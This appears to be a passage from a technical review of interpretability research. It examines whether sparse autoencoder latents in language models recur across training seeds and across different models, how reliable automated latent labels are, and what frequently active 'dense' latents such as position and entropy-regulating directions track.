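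The scores across SAE seeds could help distinguish these possibilities. If a polysemantic latent scored 0.8 in new SAEs trained on the same Pythia model but only 0.1 in Mamba, the models would probably differ in whatever it tracks. If it scored 0.1 in both, retraining the SAE would have been enough to lose it, so the low score in Mamba would not show that the models differ. Wang and colleagues computed what this test needs, but they compare all three settings only by complexity, not by monosemanticity.

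More complex latents clearly match less well when the model changes, but this link is weaker when only the SAE changes. This could mean that complex latents are more likely to reappear in a new SAE than in a new model, which would point to a real difference between models. But the link is weaker partly because single-token latents match less well across SAE seeds than slightly more complex ones do, and nobody has explained why. Complex latents are also not necessarily hard to describe. GPT-4o gave its top complexity scores to latents with a coherent theme.

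### How far can the ratings be trusted?

Ten snippets are not much to judge a latent by. Latent 2 from the earlier example fires on the second item of a series, but it would look polysemantic to a labeller that missed this pattern. The strongest snippets can also make a latent look more interpretable than it is, since it may have a clear theme in those snippets and fire on unrelated tokens at lower activation values.

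Human experts rated some of the same latents. Their complexity ratings of 64 latents shared 29% of their variance with GPT-4o's, and their monosemanticity ratings of 32 latents shared only 17%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.41. The prompt in the appendix asks for a score from 1 to 5, but the results use only 1 and 2.

Unreliable ratings would normally blur a relationship with MPPC, but the boundary at 0.2 looks sharp. The true relationship may be very strong, or GPT-4o may be rating something narrower than whether a latent can be described, such as whether the same word keeps appearing in the snippets. Latents that fire on a single word also match best between models, so the second explanation would produce a sharp boundary without showing much about latents with subtler themes.

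Wang and colleagues list latent 880 in Pythia's layer 10, with its match in Mamba, among four uninterpretable pairs with correlations below 0.2. The same two latents appear elsewhere in the paper with a higher correlation, and there GPT-4o describes the Pythia latent as representing the concept of being. Four of the six snippets printed for the pair in the uninterpretable list contain "be" or "been". One of the figures may have the wrong index, but if the indices are right, at least one latent in this small sample of uninterpretable ones has a reasonable label.

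This evidence doesn't cover features that never became latents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs find only some of a model's features, that no fully reliable method locates the rest, and that these rarer, more nuanced features may behave differently across models. Their averages therefore describe only the features the SAEs captured, which are probably the easier ones.

### What other studies did with unmatched latents

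Nagaraj and colleagues looked for latents that exist only in Mamba and called them "dark matter", a term that usually means SAE error. They compared the middle layer of Mamba-130M with that of Pythia-70M on ten million tokens of Wikipedia, and counted a latent as firing whenever its value was above zero. Their figure of 99.98% aligned latents is not very informative, for the reasons given in the previous section, but they also describe the three latents that fell below the cutoff.

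Two of the three latents are easy to describe. One fires on the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and the other on the slashes in web addresses. Only the third is polysemantic, firing on times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and some capital letters in Spanish text. Its closest match in Pythia fires only on the line break after a time in a table.

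Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba, which has to compress all earlier text into a fixed-size state, saves space by bundling unrelated formatting quirks. But their Mamba SAE had 12,288 latents, while the public SAE they used for Pythia had 32,768, and a smaller dictionary has to bundle more even if the two models have identical features. They acknowledge this confound and present the idea as a hypothesis, but they argue that dictionary size can't be the whole explanation because the bundled items are too similar, all being matters of formatting. This isn't convincing, because a small dictionary might also group similar things first.

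None of the 12,288 latents has a best-match score above 0.42. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, which also compared a small Pythia with a small Mamba, more than a quarter of the latents have a correlation above 0.95. Jaccard similarity gives the faintest activation as much weight as the strongest, so widespread faint firing may be hiding good matches. Whatever the cause, the three latents below the cutoff are not much worse matched than the rest, and this study can't show whether illegible latents are more likely to lack a counterpart.

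Comparing models trained on different languages would be a harder test, because they share neither training text nor vocabulary. *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes such a test with Goldfish, a family of small models that each learned from one language. The plan is to train an SAE on each layer of each model, feed the models translations of the same sentences, and correlate the latents' values on each sentence. The three-page paper reports no results, but its design shows how easily a study can overlook unmatched latents.

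Zhou and Salhan's plan pairs latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm and averages the score over all pairs. If the dictionaries are the same size, every latent gets a partner, even if the match is poor. A latent with no real counterpart would lower the average slightly but would not show up as unmatched. The plan then defines a universal feature as a cluster of linked latents that covers at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the languages. If every latent has a partner in every other language, every cluster will cover all the languages unless weak links are removed first, and the plan does not give a minimum correlation. Zhou and Salhan expected the universal features to be punctuation, numerals and delimiters, which are among the easiest to describe.

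In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) later compared the Goldfish models' whole activation vectors. Across 36 language pairs, last-layer CKA averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 when they shuffled the sentence pairing. They also found that a single rotation could carry information from one model to another. When they inserted rotated English activations into a German model completing a sentence about a capital city, the model usually gave the answer to the English prompt.

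The similarity of whole vectors is only weak evidence that hard-to-describe latents converge, even though the vectors include whatever those latents represent. The figure of 0.78 comes from averaging over all the tokens in a sentence, which preserves the sentence's general subject but removes much of what is specific to each token. When Zhou and colleagues compared individual words with their translations, CKA was only 0.38, against 0.03 for shuffled pairs. Part of the drop may come from errors in pairing the words or from differences in word order. But the lower figure is more relevant because latents fire on individual tokens, and even that figure depends mostly on high-variance directions. The capital-city test shows that one describable kind of content transfers between models, but it did not test anything hard to describe.

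### Describable neurons without counterparts

Before SAEs, researchers asked the same question about single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that few neurons recurred. Wang and colleagues put the share at 1% to 5%. The recurring neurons usually had clear interpretations, such as responding to a particular token or to a position in the text.

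Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Because few neurons recurred across models and few had a clear meaning, it was natural at the time to suppose that the two groups were largely the same, and that the uninterpretable majority were specific to each model.

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since challenged half of that picture. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that most neurons have one central concept and that researchers misread the classic evidence to the contrary. His main example is the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he found that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped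 flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way. He concludes that it detects pointed, V-shaped contours.

With current AI tools, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much larger open model, he counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

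These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one meaning. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines it too loosely and that several of the example neurons still look polysemantic. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata calls the audit of Qwen preliminary. A labeller that looks hard enough for a shared pattern will often find one, so a description like "V-shaped contours" should count only if it predicts the neuron's response to new images.

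Even if only 30% of GPT-2 XL's neurons had a clear meaning, rather than 70%, most of those neurons would have no counterpart among a retrained model's neurons, assuming that GPT-2 XL's neurons recur about as rarely as those of the smaller GPT-2 models. The retrained model might well represent the same concepts but spread them differently over its neurons. The comparison between Pythia and Mamba also suggests this, since fewer than 15% of Pythia's neurons had a correlation above 0.4 with any Mamba neuron, while more than half of its SAE latents exceeded 0.7. The lack of a counterpart for a single unit is therefore poor evidence that the unit is uninterpretable or that the other model lacks the feature.

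The neuron audits also cast doubt on how many of the latents below 0.2 are hard to describe. GPT-4o judged each latent from ten snippets, and current labellers found a main meaning for most of the sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL after an earlier attempt had failed on nearly all of them. If those labellers also found descriptions for many of the poorly matched latents that held up on text the labellers had not seen, the apparent link between being hard to describe and being specific to one model would be much weaker.

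## When a latent fails to reappear, is the underlying structure missing?

A latent can fail to reappear even when the model has not changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs trained on the same text in the same order that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction (the direction that makes a latent fire). A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a middle layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

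Paulo and Belrose call latents without a match "orphans". The second SAE may have failed to learn what an orphan tracked, or may represent it with different latents. The orphan may also have tracked nothing.

### Many orphans are easy to describe

Paulo and Belrose then trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, and about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58 to the eighth power). So some latents recur reliably and others hardly ever do. The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as SAEs were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

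On average, labels predicted firing better for shared latents than for orphans, but many orphans had good labels too. One orphan fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on short character strings inside longer, often non-English words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, so it doesn't show how common such orphans are, but it does show that a latent can be easy to describe even if it has no match in the other SAE.

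The share of orphans also depends heavily on how the SAE is built. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applied a similar matching rule to a dictionary of 15 latents and found that 93.3% matched between seeds. Overlap falls with larger dictionaries and with more latents active at once, and it rises with more training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, so an SAE can reconstruct a model's activations accurately long before its individual latents stabilize.

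Average consistency can be high even when many latents are orphans. *Position* (2025), a paper on why researchers should prioritize consistency, reports an average score of 0.80 across matched pairs for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latent values. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar average best cosine of 0.79 on Pythia-70M, but only about 64% of the latents had a match above 0.7 in both of the other SAEs they trained.

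Other reports reflect how the experiment was set up. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) examined "archetypal" SAEs, which tie latents to examples in the data and had seemed unusually stable. They pointed out that every run had started from identical decoder directions. Without that shared start, the method had no stability advantage in their tests.

### Which latents come back?

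With only two SAEs, a latent either has a match or doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents of which 64 were active at a time. They took one SAE as the anchor and estimated, for each of its latents, the probability of reappearing in a new run:

p̂ᵢ = (1/95) × Σₖ 1[ maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7 ]

Here eᵢ is the direction of latent i in the anchor, and eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the direction of latent j in the k-th of the other 95 SAEs. The bracket is 1 if that SAE has any latent close enough to latent i, and 0 otherwise. Several anchor latents may share a counterpart, but requiring one-to-one matches gave nearly the same matched set.

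Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and about 10% unstable. The unstable share fell with more training but flattened at around 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

Removing the unstable latents did much less damage than removing stable ones. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. By those averages, the unstable group fired more in total than the stable group, but removing it barely changed the explained variance and only modestly worsened the model's next-token predictions.

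The labels of stable and unstable latents also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable latent fires on words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the labels alone with 88% accuracy on a test of 100. The unstable latents can therefore be interpreted, and most of them seem to track spelling.

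The word counts cover only latents whose labels had a detection score above 0.7, which is a lenient filter. Gerasimov and colleagues scored each label on 14 snippets. They chose 12 of these either because the latent fires strongly there or by sampling weighted by importance. If the latent fires in all 12, a scorer that always answers "yes" gets 0.86. Perfect scores are more informative because they also require answering "no" on snippets where the latent doesn't fire, and they were 4.5 times as common among stable latents.

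To check that stability reflects something the model learned, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a randomly initialized GPT-2. Across a wide range of cosine cutoffs, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable, although some labels still scored well. So the SAE method and the input text alone don't explain the large stable group in the trained GPT-2.

A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for "the same latent", however. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a latent from an image model's activations, then separately removed its match from another SAE, and compared the two changes in the model's output. The squared difference between what the two latents add at the layer itself, as a share of what the first one adds, is

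1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of their directions, ρ the cosine of their firing patterns, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. With identical firing and a cosine of 0.7, this comes to 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6. Li's limit for calling two effects the same was 0.25. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed in the output test, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and a simple rule that predicted most passes correctly required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96.

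Comparing directions alone can also be misleading. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two SAEs can both reconstruct activations perfectly while containing a pair of latents with identical directions that never fire together. In practice, latents matched by direction seem to agree more closely. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the firing of their stable latents and that of the matched latents.

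### Different latents, same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues next measured the effective rank of the unstable latents as a group, which is roughly the number of dimensions their directions fill, with weakly used dimensions counting for less. The unstable latents filled about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 activation dimensions, while equally large groups of stable latents filled about 80%.

They then found the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents and measured how well these accounted for another SAE's unstable latents. The directions fit the second SAE's latents nearly as well as the first's. On its own, this is not very strong evidence. The subspace is lower-rank only by comparison, since it still has about 450 dimensions (59% of 768), and a random subspace of that size would contain 59% of the squared length of an average direction. The SAEs also learned from identical activations,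 so every run would tend to learn latents along the directions in which those activations vary most. Gerasimov and colleagues do not report the same test on the GPT-2 with random weights, so we can't tell how much agreement arises without any learned structure.

A second test by Gerasimov and colleagues is more convincing. They trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable latents from their directions, and it worked nearly as well on an SAE that wasn't used in training. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it found with the share of its "unstable" labels that were correct, was about 0.7. If a tenth of latents are unstable, labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.18. Unstable latents therefore occupy a recognisable region of activation space that stays in place when the individual latents change.

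A region can persist across SAEs even when none of its latents do. Suppose a model uses a plane to represent many shades of some property, so that activations can point anywhere in it. SAE latents can't take negative values, but one SAE could still reach every point in the plane with three directions, at 0°, 120° and 240°, using at most two at a time. Another could do equally well with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest pair across the two sets is 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so all six latents would count as orphans under a cutoff of 0.7, even though both SAEs had captured the plane perfectly.

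Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this kind of ambiguity is enough to produce unstable latents, using an artificial dataset with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, and they trained TopK SAEs on these activations from several seeds. Latents for the 80 unrestricted features reappeared almost every time and closely matched the true directions. Latents for the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, but the subspace they spanned was more similar between seeds than expected by chance.

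Rotation within the plane can't fully explain that 0.25. With four evenly spaced latents, every direction in the plane is within 45° of one of them, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.71. If each SAE had twenty latents at random angles in the plane, a latent in one would have a match in the other more than 99% of the time. So either the SAEs have only a few latents in the plane, or many of the latents bunch together or point partly out of it. In a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, coming close to every direction would take an enormous number of latents, so rotation alone could easily leave some unmatched.

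The artificial data also shows that part of a missing feature can end up in the SAE error. When only one unstable latent is active and the SAE gets everything else right, adding the SAE error to that latent's contribution gives back the true feature. Gerasimov and colleagues collected such sums, grouped them into clusters and recovered part of the 20 features. Some of what looks like unexplained error may therefore be the part of a feature that a poorly chosen latent misses. However, the method requires knowing the number of hidden features in advance, and fixing the recovered directions and retraining the encoder did not improve explained variance.

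### A shared direction in real models

The clearest real case involves a single direction. In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector become extremely large on certain tokens, and these massive activations can put nearly all the variance along one direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs from several seeds on each of ten models, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. This direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. The SAEs reconstructed it almost exactly, but each run built it from a different set of latents.

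Two SAEs can produce the same vector from latents that don't match. To produce (6, 0, 0), one SAE might use the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with a value of 5, so that the second entries cancel. Another might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), also with values of 5, so that the third entries cancel. The cosine between any latent from the first SAE and any latent from the second is 0.36, too low to count as a match. Parts that cancel like this may also be why some latents in the artificial dataset did not reappear.

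Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles. Each model had 38 to 106 of them, about 1% of the latents that ever fired, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred between seeds. Of the 50 latents whose removal most harmed GPT-2's predictions, 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. This result and the finding that unstable latents hardly matter can both be true because tiles are so few. Across all latents, they also found that more important ones were slightly more likely to recur.

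Much of a tile's apparent importance is an artefact. Removing one of the pair in the example leaves (3, 4, 0) or (3, −4, 0), which has a large sideways component the model never produced. Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top latent in four models, and this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole latent.

A penalty on total latent activity could also make the choice of latents consistent. It favours a single latent along (1, 0, 0), which needs a value of 6, over two tiles with a total of 10. Adding such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that only 0.3% of latents were unstable in SAEs trained with the older activity penalty, against 9.8% in TopK SAEs with about the same number of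 active latents, though the SAEs trained with the penalty explained less variance (0.833 against 0.892). These results suggest that instability often comes from a training objective that leaves several solutions equally good. A consistent solution may still not be the one the model uses, because the penalty would favour small totals regardless of how the model works.

Tiles account for only a small part of the problem. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations without the main direction, then added it back. The top latents then recurred 73% to 99.5% of the time in affected models, but the share of the whole dictionary that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%.

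### Concepts with several valid descriptions

Some of the remaining instability could come from concepts that do not correspond to single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts such as age, temperature, colour and the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. Each forms a smooth, often curved shape, which they call a manifold. When they moved an activation along the shape, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's output also changed smoothly.

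An SAE can represent a manifold by devoting a small, fixed group of latents to the subspace that contains it, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, or by tiling it, with each latent firing on one stretch. In both cases there are many equally good choices, because one can rotate the directions that span the subspace or move the boundaries between stretches. One run might produce a latent for "Tuesday to Thursday", and the next might produce one for "Monday to Wednesday" instead.

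Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on 48 artificial shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. The SAE captured the shapes best when the number of latents it could use at once was close to the number of shapes in each activation. With too few, it spread its latents across unrelated shapes, and with too many, several redundant latents fired on each point. The SAEs for Llama showed this redundancy, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. These SAEs needed many more latents to reconstruct a concept well than the concept's subspace has dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others tracked the decade.

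This fits the earlier suggestion that some hard-to-describe latents are arcs of a larger shape. But Bhalla and colleagues present seed dependence as a consequence of their theory and did not retrain SAEs to measure it. They also chose most of the concepts in advance from things people can name. An automatic search found one more shape, related to measurement error and uncertainty in science, but it was also easy to describe. Nobody has yet shown that the spelling latents that dominate the unstable group in GPT-2 belong to manifolds.

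In the search for such groups, comparing decoder directions failed to sort latents by concept, and latents that divide up a manifold often have unrelated directions. Statistics on which latents fire together, or avoid firing together, worked better. A comparison that matches orphans one at a time by direction could therefore miss a manifold that both SAEs represent.

### Are isolated latents just noise?

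Lim and colleagues present evidence that seems to count against shared subspaces. They measured how crowded each latent is by its average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents recurred more often than isolated ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite because a dense region would leave room for many alternative choices. Ranking latents by crowding alone placed a stable latent above an unstable one about 82% of the time, compared with 61% when ranking by how often they fire. Lim and colleagues suggest that isolated latents may arise by chance from the starting weights.

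There is good evidence that the stable latents really are the same in both SAEs. A latent and its match usually fired on the same tokens, most reliably in the most crowded regions, while the next-closest latent hardly correlated at all. If crowded latents only seemed stable because a dense region always contains something within the cutoff, we would expect their matches to fire on different tokens.

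The crowding result is less informative about the unstable latents. In the example of the plane, each SAE's three latents are 120° apart and so have no close neighbours, yet they are unstable because the same plane contains many equally good alternatives. Latents can therefore be isolated individually and still span few dimensions as a group. So the crowding result is compatible with what Gerasimov and colleagues found, but it is equally compatible with many isolated latents being noise. When Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from highly reproducible latents and trained it briefly, some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction and are not pure noise.

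### Does the same hold between models?

All of this evidence about unstable latents comes from retraining SAEs on one fixed model. It supports the view that when a latent fails to reappear, the underlying structure is often still present in that model, but it does not show that a separately trained model has the same structure.

Gerasimov and colleagues did repeat their measurements on three models, always comparing SAEs trained on the same model. With 16,384 latents, the shares were:

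| Model | Layer | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6% | 42.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 6.2% | 51.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 6.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% |

The table's figures for layer 7 of GPT-2 are somewhat lower than those in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of SAE designs. Every model has both stable and unstable latents, but the sizes of the two groups vary a lot, and with 65,536 latents the unstable share in layer 7 of Pythia jumped to 46.8%. The table shows that seed dependence is common, but it can't show whether the unstable latents of GPT-2 and Pythia span corresponding subspaces, which Gerasimov and colleagues did not test.

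Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which latents of Pythia-70M would recur, using crowding and five other simple statistics. It worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models. On GPT-2, after they rescaled the statistics, it ranked pairs correctly 77% of the time, compared with 82% for a classifier trained on GPT-2. Stable latents thus have similar statistical properties in different models, but they could still represent different things.

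Separately trained networks have been found to share subspaces, but this has not been shown for SAE latents that fail to recur. Li cites earlier work by Li and others that matched individual neurons between two networks and found that some had a single partner while others corresponded only as groups spanning the same subspace. *PhysSAE* (2026) examined small networks trained to solve physics equations. Latents matched poorly between SAE seeds, with an average cosine of about 0.35, but a measure of how concentrated the causally important latents were stayed stable even when the networks were retrained. Networks could agree on this measure without sharing any subspace.

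Theory gives a reason to expect some manifolds to converge across models. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that this regularity makes word-embedding models arrange the months in a circle, and their predictions also match large language models. The circle survived at moderate embedding sizes even when they removed every sentence containing two months. Models trained on similar text should therefore learn the same circle. The argument applies to concepts whose members are related by something like distance in time or space, and it is unclear whether fragments of spelling such as "Tor" have any comparable regularity.

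## Do dense latents recur across models?

The latents that don't recur between SAE runs are mostly rarely active, whereas dense latents are active on more than 10% of tokens. Several kinds of dense signal appear in many language models, but the evidence is mostly that these signals have the same function across models, not that their activations rise and fall on the same tokens. The best evidence so far for matching activations comes from neurons that track position.

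### Why researchers suspected an artefact

SAE training favours explaining each activation with few latents, so a latent that fires on 30% of tokens looks like a failure of that training. Dense latents also tend to get poor labels. When EleutherAI labelled more than 7,000 latents from SAEs for Pythia-160M, the labels for the latents that fired most often scored lowest. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind warned that averaging label scores over randomly chosen latents can hide this problem. For example, percentages from Sun and colleagues imply that an SAE at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B has a little over 100 dense latents among 16,384, which is less than 1% of the dictionary, but at least ten of them are active on the average token.

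One response to dense latents was to penalize frequent firing during training. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that these latents might be the axes of a subspace the model uses on most tokens. If so, splitting them into latents that fire less often could improve interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's features.

Sun and colleagues tested where the density comes from. They deleted the subspace spanned by the layer 25 dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE still learned many dense ones. They got the same result with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

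If SAE training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have formed after the deletion. The experiment is good evidence that something in the model's activations causes them, but it is less clear what. The control group had the same number of latents but probably carried much less variance, so the SAE may have formed dense latents because the deleted signals were large, not because they were meaningful.

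The experiment also concerns the subspace, not the individual latents in it. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that SAEs trained with different random seeds learn the same dense subspace but different dense latents. Dense latents are often active together, as Sun and colleagues note, so an SAE has many equally good ways to mix them. EleutherAI found that the most frequent latents were usually the ones shared between seeds, but it did not separately examine latents active more than 10% of the time.

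### Why dense latents come in pairs

To measure how closely dense latents form opposite pairs, Sun and colleagues compared each latent i with every other latent j:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of: cos(encoderᵢ, encoderⱼ) × cos(decoderᵢ, decoderⱼ)

If the two encoder directions have a cosine of −0.95 and the two decoder directions −0.98, the score is 0.93. Two near-copies of one latent would also score high, but Sun and colleagues found none. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Dense latents also scored high in GPT-2 and in other SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

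Latent 3 in the earlier example points along (0, 1, 0) and fires on four tokens in ten. A partner along (0, −1, 0) would fire on other tokens. Together they would cover one line, which takes two latents because latent values can't be negative.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out when this split is the best solution. Suppose the model's value along the line is equally often 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. A single latent that measures upwards from 1 takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. If the SAE's bias sits at the median, 3, one latent can cover 4 and 5 and its partner 1 and 2, for a total of 6. Dorrell proved that an ideal SAE never needs more than two latents for a line. When the penalty on activity is small, it uses two if the variable is away from its minimum more than half the time. At most half of the values lie on each side of the median,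 which would explain why dense latents rarely fire on more than half of all tokens.

The proof assumes a penalty on total latent activity, but the SAEs that Sun and colleagues used limit how many latents are active. It therefore doesn't fully explain their pairs, though the ban on negative values is probably the main cause. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes an SAE without that ban, in which one latent can represent both ends of an axis, such as positive and negative sentiment. Finding pairs in both GPT-2 and Gemma is weak evidence of convergence, because any dense variable could produce a pair and the two models' variables might be unrelated.

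### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automatic test for each:

| Class | Test | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Above 0.4, in either direction |
| Context-binding | Share of changes caused by steering that go in the intended direction | Above 0.75 |
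| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction lying in ten directions that barely affect the output scores | Above 0.2 |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 tokens the latent promotes or suppresses most that start with the same character | At least 90% |
| Meaningful-word | How well "noun, verb, adjective or adverb" predicts firing (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Above 0.75 |
| Principal component | Cosine with the direction of highest variance | Above 0.75 |

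The researchers chose the classification's cutoffs for illustration, and a few latents fit two classes. The classification still explains less than half of the dense latents, and the researchers suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. It also covers mainly one model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity setting per layer.

**Position.** Sun and colleagues measured the activation along each dense latent's direction in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. Some directions tracked the distance from the start of the text, and others the distance from the last full stop or line break. Latents that tracked position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, while those that tracked position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted only for formatting, so they seem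 to track real paragraphs. It makes sense for position latents to be dense, because a model can use the position in the sentence at every token, for instance to predict when a full stop is due.

**Entropy regulation.** A language model's last step multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some directions in the activation barely affect these scores directly, but they can still change the predicted probabilities because the model first normalises the activation, dividing it by its overall size. Suppose the part of the activation that affects the scores has length 3. Adding a component of length 4 at right angles to it, in one of the other directions, raises the total length to 5. After normalisation, the part that affects the scores is 60% as large as it was without the addition. If the two leading tokens were 3 points apart, or odds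 of about 20 to 1, they are now 1.8 points apart, or about 6 to 1. The ranking is unchanged, but the model is less confident. Researchers measure this as higher entropy, which means the probability is spread more evenly over the tokens.

At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents passed the nullspace test, but three quarters of those were dense, accounting for 40% of all dense latents. Deleting the direction of one of them, latent 14325, changed the output entropy far more than deleting random latents did. The change shrank substantially when Sun and colleagues held the normalisation factor fixed, as expected from the mechanism. The combined activation of this latent and its partner also correlated strongly with entropy. Other latents in the class had almost no effect on entropy, so passing the nullspace test does not establish that a latent regulates confidence.

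**Context-binding.** Some pairs in the middle layers fire on long stretches of text, and the active partner often switches when the topic changes. What each partner stands for depends on the text: a layer-12 pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues think such a pair could work like a register, a slot that tracks whichever concept is currently active.

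To test this, they had Gemma continue a text of at least 400 tokens. They erased the line covered by a pair and then added one partner's direction at twice the strength it had earlier in that text. Another language model judged whether the continuation resembled the phrases on which the first or the second partner had fired. For one layer-13 pair, 81.5% of the changes from the unsteered continuation went in the intended direction, compared with about half expected from random changes. For the 11 pairs listed as scoring highest, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it compared the continuations with phrases from the same text, and 53% to 80% unclear when the phrases came from other texts.

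Steering therefore clearly has an effect within a text. But the rise in unclear cases is weaker evidence for registers than it looks, because a continuation about casinos will resemble other phrases about casinos more than phrases about healthcare, whatever the latent represents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs might instead encode general properties that are hard to put into words. The same comparison on ordinary sparse latents would show how much of the increase comes from the change of topic.

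### How an unlabelled latent gets a description

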